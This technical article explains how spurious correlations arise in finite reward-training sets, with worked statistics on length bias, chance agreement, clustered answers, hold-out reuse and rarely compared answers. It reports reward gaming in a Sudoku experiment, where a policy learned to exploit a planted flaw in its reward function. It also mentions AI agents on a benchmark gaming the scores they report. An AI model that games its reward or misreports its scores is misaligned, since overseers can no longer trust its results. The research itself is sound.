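# Spurious correlations in finite reward-training sets

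## Samples, populations and shortcuts in reward training

Reward training scores what a machine-learning system produces and adjusts the system towards higher scores. Developers use it to turn language models into assistants and to train programs that play games or steer robots. The scores usually come from a limited set of examples that people or programs have graded. A spurious correlation in such a set is a link between the grade and some feature that does not make an answer good. Length is the standard example. If the longer answers in the set have better grades, a system can score well in training by learning "longer is better", then fail on new questions where that rule does not hold.

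A spurious correlation in a reward-training set may arise by chance in the particular examples, or it may hold throughout the source they came from. The two cases have different remedies, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

### From states to a trained policy

A *state* (s) is the situation the system must respond to. For a language model, it is the prompt and any conversation before it. An *answer* (a) is the system's output in that state, such as an action in a game or a reply in a dialogue. To build a reward-training set, developers draw states from some source, collect one or more answers to each, and have a grader label them. A label may be a grade (r), such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a comparison. For comparisons, the unit of data is a *preference pair*, which consists of two answers to the same state and a label marking the better one.

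Reward-training labels can come from people or from an automatic procedure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of answer length in reward training, uses three datasets. In WebGPT (19,600 examples), human annotators compared long answers to open questions. In Stack (100,000 pairs), the answer with more upvotes on a technical forum counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the label followed from the instruction. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) studies a setting with no separate grading step, where the data are a previously recorded log of states, actions and rewards.

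A *reward model* is a model that developers train on the labels so that it can score answers nobody has graded. For preference pairs the usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a score R(s, a) and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

P(a₁ beats a₂ | s) = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

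Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) sets out the standard form of training, which minimises the average of −log σ(R(s, winner) − R(s, loser)) over the pairs in the set. Adding the same constant to every score in one state doesn't change this loss, so the pairs only give information about score differences between answers to the same state. Training can also reduce the loss by using any feature that separates winners from losers in the set. If the winners are mostly longer, putting some weight on length reduces the loss, whatever the reason for the pattern.

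The *policy* is the model that produces the answers. During training, it answers states, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Some methods don't need a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, using a loss of the same logistic form. Where a program can check an answer, its grade can serve as the reward. All of these methods still depend on a finite set of states, answers and labels.

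### What a finite set pins down

The reward-training set is a sample from a *training population* (P), the distribution of states, answers and grades that the collection process would produce if it ran for ever. That distribution has three factors:

P(s, a, r) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(r | s, a).

The first factor describes which states come up, the second which answers they receive, and the third how graders respond to a given answer. For preference pairs, the second factor supplies two answers and the third a label for the better one. The sample contains a few of the many possible states and a few answers to each.

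The total number of grades can therefore be misleading. A thousand grades may come from a thousand mathematics problems with one answer each, or from ten problems with a hundred answers each. The ten-problem set gives a good estimate of how length relates to correctness on those ten problems, but a poor estimate for problems in general. Suppose the easy problems among the ten happen to call for long solutions. Long answers will then look more reliable, and another hundred answers per problem will only reinforce that impression. The thousand-problem set avoids this, but it has no two answers to the same problem to compare, so differences between answers are mixed with differences in problem difficulty.

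In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), Ye, Zheng and colleagues list limited data and sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlation. When data are limited, several hypotheses fit them equally well, and training tends to settle on one of the simplest. A *shortcut* is a simple rule that a model can learn from a spurious correlation in the data. It uses one or a few features to predict the grade in the training set, but those features aren't what makes an answer good. For example, a model may learn to predict the grade from an answer's length, which is easier to compute from the text than correctness.

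### Length and correctness in three distributions

After training, the system operates on a *distribution of use* (Q), which consists of the states users bring and the answers that occur in those states, including the trained policy's own. The correlation between length and correctness can therefore differ across the sample, P and Q.

Suppose a set has twenty graded answers, ten long and ten short. Eight of the long answers and four of the short ones are correct, so the correlation between length and correctness is about 0.41. The rule "long answers are correct, short ones are not" errs on two long answers and four short ones, or 30% of the set. Suppose also that in the distribution of use, half of all answers are correct whatever their length, so the rule errs half the time. The table adds two possible training populations, each with equal numbers of long and short answers.

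| Where the rule is applied | Long answers correct | Short answers correct | Error of the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of twenty | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Population A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Population B | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Distribution of use | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The twenty answers could have come from either population. In population A, the pattern arose by chance, which can easily happen in a sample this small. In population B, the pattern is real and disappears only when the system is put into use.

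A fresh draw from P separates the two cases, because the rule's error rises to 50% under A and stays at 30% under B. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) bases its classification of learned rules on this test. Rules that fit the training data but fail on new data from the same distribution are said to use "overfitting features". The paper reserves "shortcut" for rules that pass this test but fail on data from a different distribution, whereas here the word covers both kinds. The fresh draw has to include new states as well. If developers split a set at random by answer, the same problems end up on both sides, and the check misses correlations that arose by chance from the choice of problems.

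Correlations within a sample of real preference data are simple to measure. Singhal and colleagues counted how often the longer answer in a pair was also the preferred one, and found 55.7% in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. If the comparisons are roughly independent, chance alone would seldom move this share more than about one percentage point from 50% in a set the size of WebGPT. The preference for length in these sets therefore mostly reflects the populations they were drawn from.

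They also recorded how training changed the length of the policy's answers. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Answers in the three preference sets averaged 169, 236 and 45 tokens, respectively, so in each case training had moved Q away from P, and the policy wrote longer answers than the average one the reward model had learned from.

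These are small models from 2023, but newer models still show the link. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between score and length of 0.37 and 0.27 for two eight-billion-parameter reward models, from AllenAI and Skywork, on the benchmark RewardBench 2, even though their training was meant to remove length bias. However, such a correlation does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users explicitly ask for length. It is still unclear how much of the link is legitimate, and the amount probably varies with the task.

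### Splitting the error

The same distinctions apply to any learned rule h. Write error(h, D) for the share of cases in D on which h gives the wrong grade. Then

error(h, Q) − error(h, sample) = [error(h, P) − error(h, sample)] + [error(h, Q) − error(h, P)].

The equation holds for every rule because error(h, P) is added once and subtracted once. In the table, the left side is 20 percentage points for both populations. The first bracket accounts for all 20 under A, and the second accounts for all 20 under B. The brackets can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

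The first bracket is the error that comes from seeing a sample instead of the population, and it is the one that a study of finite reward-training sets should examine. It would average zero for a rule fixed before anyone looked at the data. A learned rule is different because training selected it for its low error on this sample, which favours rules that do better on the sample than on the population. More independent draws from P shrink the first bracket but not the second. To reduce the second, developers have to change what they sample or how they train.

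Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a related result for DPO in a simplified setting, where the policy's preferences are a weighted sum of features. They divide the loss after deployment into an estimation term, which shrinks as the number of preference pairs grows, and a shift term, which remains however many pairs are used. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) drew a similar distinction for image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They repeated the procedure that had produced the ImageNet test set and ran existing classifiers on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the roughly one point expected from random error on 10,000 images. They attributed most of the drop to a difference between the two image populations, despite their efforts to match them,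 and found little evidence that it came from years of tuning to the old test set.

In reward training the second bracket can become far larger, because the policy changes Q while it learns. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, showed this with Sudoku grids, where a program can check every answer. They trained a reward function on a million grids, half labelled "valid" and half "invalid". They planted 500 invalid grids ending in the digit 7 among those labelled "valid", and let no other grid end in 7. The reward function was right on 99.3% of held-out grids from the same source, so its error on P was tiny. But it classified all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on as valid. Such grids were rare in P, but when the researchers trained a policy against the reward function, about 85% of the policy's grids, which make up Q,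 came to end in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled "valid" produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

Both brackets are called spurious correlation in the literature. In statistics, the term means any correlation that is not causal, whether it arises from coincidence or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate both cases with the moon. Air quality may correlate with the moon's phase in one sample through sampling error, but the correlation disappears in a new sample. Tidal range and brightness at night correlate in repeated samples because the moon's phase affects both. Of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 4% used the causal criterion. The most common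 criterion, used in 44%, was whether a correlation generalises to unseen data, which does not specify whether those data come from P or from Q.

Jin and colleagues use "spurious" for a correlation that arises by chance in the sample. A log may contain a poor course of action that happened to earn a large reward, and a policy trained on the log will then copy it. Recent work on preference data mostly uses the word for a correlation in the population from which the data are drawn. Moya and colleagues state that the effect they study comes from the structure of the data and not from finite samples. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which builds on their proposal to train on pairs of equally good answers, adds that more comparisons from the same distribution do not remove the effect.

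Some formal definitions don't refer to the sample. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut as a solution with near-optimal loss on the training distribution and very high loss on another. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) requires the relation between the label and the spurious features to differ between the training and test distributions. The length rule learned from population A would not count under either definition, although it loses the same 20 points as the rule learned from population B.

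A *chance correlation* is present in the sample but absent from P, and it shrinks as the number of independent samples grows. A *population correlation* links a shortcut to the grade in P itself, so more samples only make the estimate of it more precise. One sample can contain both. If length and correctness correlate at 0.41 in the twenty answers and at 0.25 in the population, the difference of 0.16 is due to chance, and the remaining 0.25 would persist however many more answers were sampled. A population correlation does no harm as long as it also holds in Q.

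## Chance agreement in a small set of graded answers

Chance correlations are easiest to study when nothing else can link a feature to the grade. Suppose a reward-training set holds 100 answers to 100 different questions, 50 of them correct and 50 incorrect. Each answer has 10,000 yes/no features, such as whether it contains a particular word. Each feature is present in half of all answers and is unrelated to correctness and to the other features. The rule "correct if the feature is present" is then right half the time in the training population for every feature, but some of these rules do much better in the sample by chance.

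### The best of 10,000 irrelevant features

The number of answers on which a single feature agrees with the grade behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one, so 60% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 answers. A developer who picked one feature in advance would seldom see a correlation above 0.2.

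Training searches all the features at once, so the largest correlation matters more than the typical one. If p features have sample correlations r₁, …, rₚ that are roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, the expected value of the largest, M, is at most √(2 ln p / n). The proof is short. For any t > 0,

exp(t · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ E[exp(tr₁)] + … + E[exp(trₚ)] = p · exp(t² / 2n).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln p)/t + t/(2n), and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2n ln p), where it equals √(2 ln p / n). The features don't have to be independent of one another, so the bound also covers overlapping features, such as length in words and length in sentences.

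With 100 answers and 10,000 features, the bound is 0.43. The exact expected maximum of 10,000 independent normal draws is 3.85 standard deviations, which gives 0.39. This rises to about 0.40 if training can also use a feature in reverse ("correct if absent"). The best feature therefore agrees with the grade on about 70% of the sample, although its true rate is 50%.

With 10,000 answers, the bound falls to 0.043 and the best feature agrees with the grade about 52% of the time. The number of features matters far less, because the bound depends on its logarithm. For 100 answers, going from 10,000 features to a million raises the bound only from 0.43 to 0.53. However, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that, for a fixed sample size, the largest irrelevant correlation can get close to 1 as features are added.

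In very small sets, some features match every grade by chance. With 10 answers, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, so about 10 of the 10,000 features do. Each has zero training error, so the set can't distinguish it from the correct rule. With 20 answers, the expected number of perfect matches is only about 0.01. Partial agreement persists in much larger sets, as shown by the feature that matches 70% of the grades in a set of 100 answers.

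Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, define the maximum spurious correlation as the highest sample correlation that any weighted combination of s features, chosen from p, can have with a variable unrelated to all of them. For single independent features in large samples, they show that n·M² stays below 2 ln p − ln ln p + t with probability of about exp(−e^(−t/2)/√π), where M now includes features used in reverse. In the constructed set, this puts the 95th percentile at about 0.46, so a developer who searched 10,000 features and found one with a correlation of 0.42 would have no good reason to think the relationship is real. Under the same theory, the best weighted pair of irrelevant features reaches roughly 0.55, though the approximation is rough for only 100 answers.

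Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with gene-expression data from 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed ones. They argue that this fit should be compared with the distribution of best fits obtained by choosing 25 irrelevant measurements from a pool of the same size. They call a fit a spurious discovery if it does not exceed the 90th or 95th percentile of that distribution.

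### Many answers to the same questions

The bound assumes that the answers are independent, but developers often collect many answers to each question. Answers to one question tend to resemble one another, because an easy question yields mostly correct answers and a hard one mostly incorrect ones. The *intraclass correlation* (icc) measures this resemblance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between repeated trials of one task. With n answers in total and m answers per question, the effective sample size is

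n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × icc).

The denominator is the *design effect*, a correction from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish. With 100 questions and 100 answers to each, n is 10,000. An icc of 0.1 reduces that to about 917 effective answers, and an icc of 0.5 to about 198. Collecting more answers to the same questions barely helps, because n_eff can't exceed the number of questions divided by the icc. At an icc of 0.5, a million answers to these 100 questions would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent ones.

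The icc to use in the formula depends on what the developer is estimating. For average correctness, it is the icc of the grades. For the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the grade, it is the feature's icc multiplied by the grade's, because answers to the same question repeat evidence only to the extent that both the feature and the grade stay the same. If the grades have an icc of 0.5, a feature completely fixed by the question, such as its topic, has an icc of 1 and gives a product of 0.5. A feature with an icc of 0.2 gives a product of 0.1. If a feature varies freely among answers to the same question, the product is zero and all 10,000 answers count as separate evidence. Repeated answers therefore protect least against shortcuts that depend on the question.

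The table applies the effective sample sizes to the 10,000 irrelevant features, treating every feature in a row as having the same icc.

| Reward-training set | Effective answers | Bound on largest correlation | Typical best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 answer each | 100 | 0.43 | 69% |
| 100 questions, 100 answers each, icc 0.5 | 198 | 0.31 | 64% |
| 100 questions, 100 answers each, icc 0.1 | 917 | 0.14 | 56% |
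| 10,000 questions, 1 answer each | 10,000 | 0.043 | 52% |

Measured values of the icc vary widely. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Resampling the answers reduces the variance of the average score by at most two thirds. This corresponds to an icc of one third, so unlimited answers to one question give no more information about the average score than three independent answers would. Miller also measured clustering in real tests. On DROP, where several reading-comprehension questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the design effect was about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two standard errors differed by only 10%.

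Some sets are far more repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an average ICC of 0.90, so all the questions on one rule provide little more information than a single question. Grading the same answer repeatedly can add just as little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same language model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

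Large collections of user comparisons may not have this problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined preference data from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and found that almost no prompts were repeated and clustering had a negligible effect. The correction matters most for sets built from a short list of problems.

### Why training settles on a simple rule

Research on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple functions, suggests that a network trained on the 100 answers will often rely on the 70% feature. The network could, in principle, ignore that feature and learn what makes an answer correct.

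Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. In one synthetic dataset, a single cut along the simplest feature separated the two classes. Along every other feature, the classes alternated in five bands and took four cuts to separate. Each feature predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the simplest. Scrambling that feature reduced their predictions to chance, while scrambling all the others left the predictions intact. This happened even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

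In another dataset, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of labels, whereas each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, even after a search over training settings. These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same failures occur more widely. Their simple feature also predicted labels reliably in the population, unlike the 70% feature, which works only in the sample.

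In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define simplicity bias as reliance on a low-dimensional projection of the input, meaning that a few weighted sums of the input largely determine the output. They prove that a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on a single direction when that direction separates the classes. They also report low-dimensional dependence in models trained on real images. A reward model that scores answers by length alone would be an extreme case, since it reduces each answer to one number.

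The strength of the correlation matters too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns a spurious feature faster than the core one early in training: β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. If α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, then at 70% agreement 2α − 1 is 0.4, and the spurious feature must be more than 2.5 times as strong as the core feature to be learned faster early in training. At 50% agreement 2α − 1 is zero, so the condition cannot hold.

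### A worked theory for linear regression

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculate how much a linear model relies on a spurious feature. Each input has a core part x and a spurious part y, both with d coordinates. The label depends on x plus random noise, and y is correlated with x. In a photograph, x might be a boat and y the blue background. They fit the model by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights.

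To measure reliance on y, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, for example by putting a truck on the boat's background. They then calculate the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the background has C = 0.

The main theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a covariance matrix with no extremely large or small eigenvalues, and a number of examples that grows in proportion to d. Under these assumptions, C is close to a fixed value that depends on the covariance matrix, the true weights and λ. If the model is trained without a penalty and has enough data for a unique solution, C averages exactly zero over the label noise. With a penalty, the model generally gives the spurious part some weight.

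A version with one core and one spurious coordinate shows why. Give both coordinates a variance of 1 and a correlation of α, and let the true weights be 1 on x and 0 on y. In the large-sample version of the calculation, the fitted weight on y is

ατ / ((1 + τ)² − α²),

where τ is the effective penalty, which rises with λ. At α = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the model puts a weight of about 0.90 on x and 0.04 on y. At α = 0.9, the weights are 0.725 and 0.225. The penalty applies to squared weights, so splitting the weight between two correlated inputs costs less than putting it all on one. If either α or τ is zero, the weight on y disappears.

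In the full theory, an upper bound on C increases with the largest variance of y in any single direction. Bombari and Mondelli interpret a large value of this variance as a sign that y is simple. A plain background varies in only a few directions, so small weights on those directions can change the output a lot. The researchers tested this on photographs of boats and trucks by altering the backgrounds to spread their variance more evenly. C fell as the variance became more even.

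The shortcut is difficult to avoid through tuning alone for two further reasons. First, the penalty that minimises test error on the original distribution lies in a range where C is positive and rising, provided there is enough data relative to d and the core coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Tuning for accuracy on that distribution therefore leaves some reliance on the shortcut. Second, random-features models, which have a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer, behave like ridge regression with a positive penalty when they have many more parameters than examples, even if λ is zero.

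This theory concerns correlations in the population. In the constructed set, the irrelevant features are independent of the label in the population, so C would be zero for any weights a model had learned by chance. Those weights would instead increase the ordinary test error. The mechanism should still partly apply, because a penalised fit to a finite sample also puts weight on features that correlate with the label only in that sample.

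### Why the correct rule needs more data

A correct rule is often more complicated than a shortcut, and a small set may not contain enough evidence to justify the complication. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express this in terms of description length. A rule costs L bits to describe. Each example then costs D more bits to correct the rule's predictions, beyond what the best possible predictions would need. For N examples, the total is L + N·D. The complex rule becomes the cheaper of the two once

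N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

Suppose the correct rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and predicts every grade. A shortcut takes 13 bits, enough to pick one feature out of 10,000, and is right 70% of the time in the population. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes another 0.88 bits per answer, so the correct rule gives a shorter total description after about 1,120 answers. A more accurate shortcut takes more data to displace, about 2,100 answers if it is right 90% of the time.

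Chance correlations also weaken as the set grows. With 1,000 answers, the best of the 10,000 irrelevant features would agree with the grade only about 56% of the time. More independent data makes the correct rule feasible to learn and removes the chance correlations that could be learned instead.

The same calculation shows that chance correlations are most dangerous when the feature is simple. On 100 answers, the feature with 70% agreement saves about 12 bits, slightly less than the 13 bits needed to pick it out of 10,000. A learner that required the same number of bits for every feature would narrowly reject it. For neural networks, features differ in complexity, which Marty and colleagues measure by how quickly a network learns the feature. A feature that needed only 5 bits would save that many at about 63% agreement on 100 answers. Features that are easy to extract from a text, such as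 length, probably need few bits.

They tested the theory with images of handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was a simpler but unreliable clue. Networks relied on colour when trained on small sets and on shape when trained on larger ones. Across their experiments, which also varied other features, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The change was gradual in the networks, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. More data did not always help. When the images carried complex watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, networks with enough data moved from shape to watermarks. The correlation between watermark and label existed in the population, so a larger sample made it easier to learn.

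Shah and colleagues found that networks kept relying on a feature that predicted the label 95% of the time, even with enough data to learn the perfect features separately. This may be consistent with the findings above, because displacing a good shortcut takes more data than learning a complex feature on its own. In that experiment, the complex features saved only about a tenth of a bit per example over the simple one, so the theory predicts a switch only at a large sample size. It is unclear whether the networks would have switched with more data.

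### More questions and balanced features

The most direct remedy is to collect answers to more questions. To bring the bound on the largest irrelevant correlation below 0.1 with 10,000 features, developers need 2 ln p / 0.1², or about 1,840, independent answers. If they can collect 10,000 grades, the table shows that it is better to grade one answer to each of 10,000 questions than 100 answers to each of 100. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar comparison for 400 hand-labelled texts with an icc of 0.1. The margin of error on a 90% accuracy estimate was 4.3 percentage points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50.

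With only one answer per question, there are no answers to the same question to compare. A few answers to each of many questions is often a reasonable compromise, depending on the intraclass correlation (ICC) and on whether new questions cost more than new answers.

Another option is to balance a suspect feature so that it is equally common among correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the 70% feature appears in 35 of the 50 correct answers and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones. Developers could discard 20 correct answers that have it and 20 incorrect answers that lack it. Half of the remaining 30 answers in each grade would then have the feature, so its correlation with the grade would be zero. The regression theory supports this remedy, since C is zero whenever the core and spurious parts are uncorrelated.

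Balancing one feature does not correct the other 9,999, and discarding answers makes it more likely that one of them will closely match the grade by chance. In a set of 60, the best remaining feature would typically agree with the grade about 75% of the time, compared with 69% in the original 100. Weighting the answers wastes less data. If each of the four combinations of feature and grade receives the same total weight, the effective sample size is 84, and the best remaining feature agrees about 71% of the time. Developers could do better still by collecting 20 more correct answers without the feature and 20 more incorrect answers with it, giving a balanced set of 140.

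Balancing works only for features that someone has identified. It can also hide opposite patterns, such as when long answers do better on mathematics questions and worse on factual ones. If the feature is a legitimate part of quality, balancing also removes useful information. Counterfactual pairs separate an identified feature from the rest of the answer in a more controlled way.

### Fresh hold-outs and what happens when they are reused

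A *hold-out set* is a sample that developers keep out of training and use only to test what the system has learned. Because it is a fresh draw from the training population, it exposes a chance shortcut even if nobody has identified the shortcut beforehand. On 100 new answers to new questions, the accuracy of the 70% rule falls to about 50%, give or take 5 points.

A hold-out protects against chance agreement only if its answers played no part in choosing the rule. Suppose developers train 20 reward models that are all no better than chance and test them on the same 100 answers. If the models' errors are independent, the best will score about 59% on average. With 100 models, the best will score about 63%. Developers who pick the best model have selected a chance correlation in the hold-out, just as training selects one in the training set. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has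 a similar effect.

If developers fix the list of models in advance, a larger hold-out is enough. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the size needed to test T models as ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the allowed error and δ is the chance that any estimate is off by more than ε. For 100 models, an allowed error of 5 points and a 5% failure rate, the formula gives about 1,660 answers. The guarantee no longer applies if each result influences the next model. A new hold-out for every model would restore it but require about 166,000 answers in total.

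In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to demonstrate the problem. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hold-out examples, each with 10,000 features unrelated to a random label. They kept features whose correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small threshold, then combined them into a simple vote. With 500 features, the vote scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

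The result comes from many tiny correlations adding up. The set was large enough to keep any single irrelevant feature right only about 52% of the time. But the threshold was one standard deviation, or 0.01, and about 5% of irrelevant features exceed it in both sets with the same sign. That is roughly 500 features, with an average correlation of about 0.015. A vote of 500 independent features of that strength is right about 63% of the time in the sample.

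Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, to make reusing the hold-out safer. The analyst can access the hold-out only through the algorithm, which compares a rule's scores on the training and hold-out sets. If the scores are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hold-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget. The analyst therefore learns little about the particular examples in the hold-out. In the experiment, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth, and in a second experiment with 20 genuinely predictive features, the procedure still found a good classifier. However, the threshold and noise were smaller than the mathematical guarantee required, so the guarantee does not cover the experiment.

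The practical damage from reuse is less certain. Recht and colleagues found that years of tuning to the ImageNet test set had done little measurable harm. AI systems that search automatically for better machine-learning models may be more vulnerable. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents gaming the scores they report.

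*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap stays small in ordinary machine-learning research when repeated testing could in principle make it large. Earlier theory by Dwork and colleagues suggests one explanation. If all the feedback from a hold-out fits into k bits, the later analysis can take at most 2ᵏ courses, and the risk of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. A few pass-or-fail results therefore reveal much less about a hold-out than hundreds of precise scores.

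## Answers that were compared only a few times

A reward-training set can contain thousands of comparisons but little evidence about a particular answer. An answer that won its only comparison may be good, or the grader may have made a mistake. Its record is perfect in both cases, which can give it a high score, and reward training pushes the policy towards answers with high scores.

### A score with no upper limit

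If a grader compares answers A and B once and prefers A, the probability of this result under the Bradley-Terry model is σ(d), where d is A's score minus B's. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Since σ(d) always increases with d, a larger gap always fits better, and there is no finite best gap. If A and B are compared n times and each wins at least once, the best-fitting gap is ln(k / (n − k)), where k is the number of times A wins. With 731 wins out of 1,000, this gap is 1.00.

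The same thing happens with features. If a feature appears in winning answers but no losing ones, a linear reward model can keep improving its fit by raising that feature's weight, even if the feature is a rare word that occurs in only one winner.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how the score of a rarely compared answer can ruin a policy. In its example, three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The training set compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, its fitted score is infinitely far above the first answer's, and a policy that maximises the score always gives the third answer. With ten such answers, each compared once with the best one, the chance that at least one wins is about 96%.

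If the set of answers and the sampling proportions stayed fixed, more data would eventually correct the error, because the third answer would appear in many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove failure in a case where the third answer becomes rarer as the dataset grows. Language data can resemble this case, since new comparisons usually bring new answers. A neural reward model shares information between similar answers, which helps, but unusual answers still have few similar ones in the data.

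### Smoothing the labels

Developers often train a reward model for a single pass through the data, because its loss on new pairs tends to rise afterwards as it memorises the labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest why stopping early works. After one gradient step from equal starting scores, each answer's score is proportional to its net wins (wins minus losses). In the three-answer example, a typical unlucky set gives net wins of 461, −462 and 1, so the first answer still ranks highest. However, net wins also favour answers that graders compared often. An answer that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, so it scores higher than one that won all 50 of its comparisons.

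Their alternative, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each label y starts at 1 or 0, and two updates then alternate. The first is an ordinary gradient step of size α on the scores, using the current labels. The second moves each label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

y ← (1 − β) · y + β · σ(d).

Pairs that were compared more often have a stronger effect on the scores. With many comparisons, the gap between a pair's two scores comes to match the observed win rate before the labels have moved far, whereas the label of a pair compared only once drifts towards ½ before its scores have separated much.

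If the steps are small and no other comparison affects the pair, a single comparison produces a final score gap d that satisfies d(1 + eᵈ) = q, where q is the ratio of the pair's effective step (α times its share of all comparisons) to β. The gap is 0.05 for q = 0.1, 0.40 for q = 1 and 5.2 for q = 1,000. It is always finite, and it is small when the pair is rare enough relative to β.

The method still depends on stopping training at a suitable time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted gap for a frequently compared pair comes close to the observed win rate after enough training. But in their simplified equations, the gap eventually returns to zero if each answer in the pair has won at least once. A variant without this problem performed worse in their preliminary experiments.

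They tested the method on 60 simulated comparisons among 10 or 20 answers. Ordinary training overfitted, whereas smoothing led to the best answer, although they ran only one random seed. They also trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on prompts and answers from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, and the resulting policy's true reward fell after a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the true reward kept rising.

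These language experiments test resistance to random label noise more than to shortcuts. The larger reward model was trained on the same dataset, so any shortcut it learned counted as correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the preference data, as well as variance, may contribute to the problem.

### The best-looking of many answers

Even when scores are finite, a policy that picks the highest-scoring of many answers can pick one whose score is too high. Suppose 1,000 equally good answers each have an estimated score with a standard error of 0.5, as they would if each score averaged four independent grades with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 independent normal errors averages 3.24 standard errors, so the top answer's score is on average about 1.6 too high. This bias comes entirely from picking the largest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased on its own.

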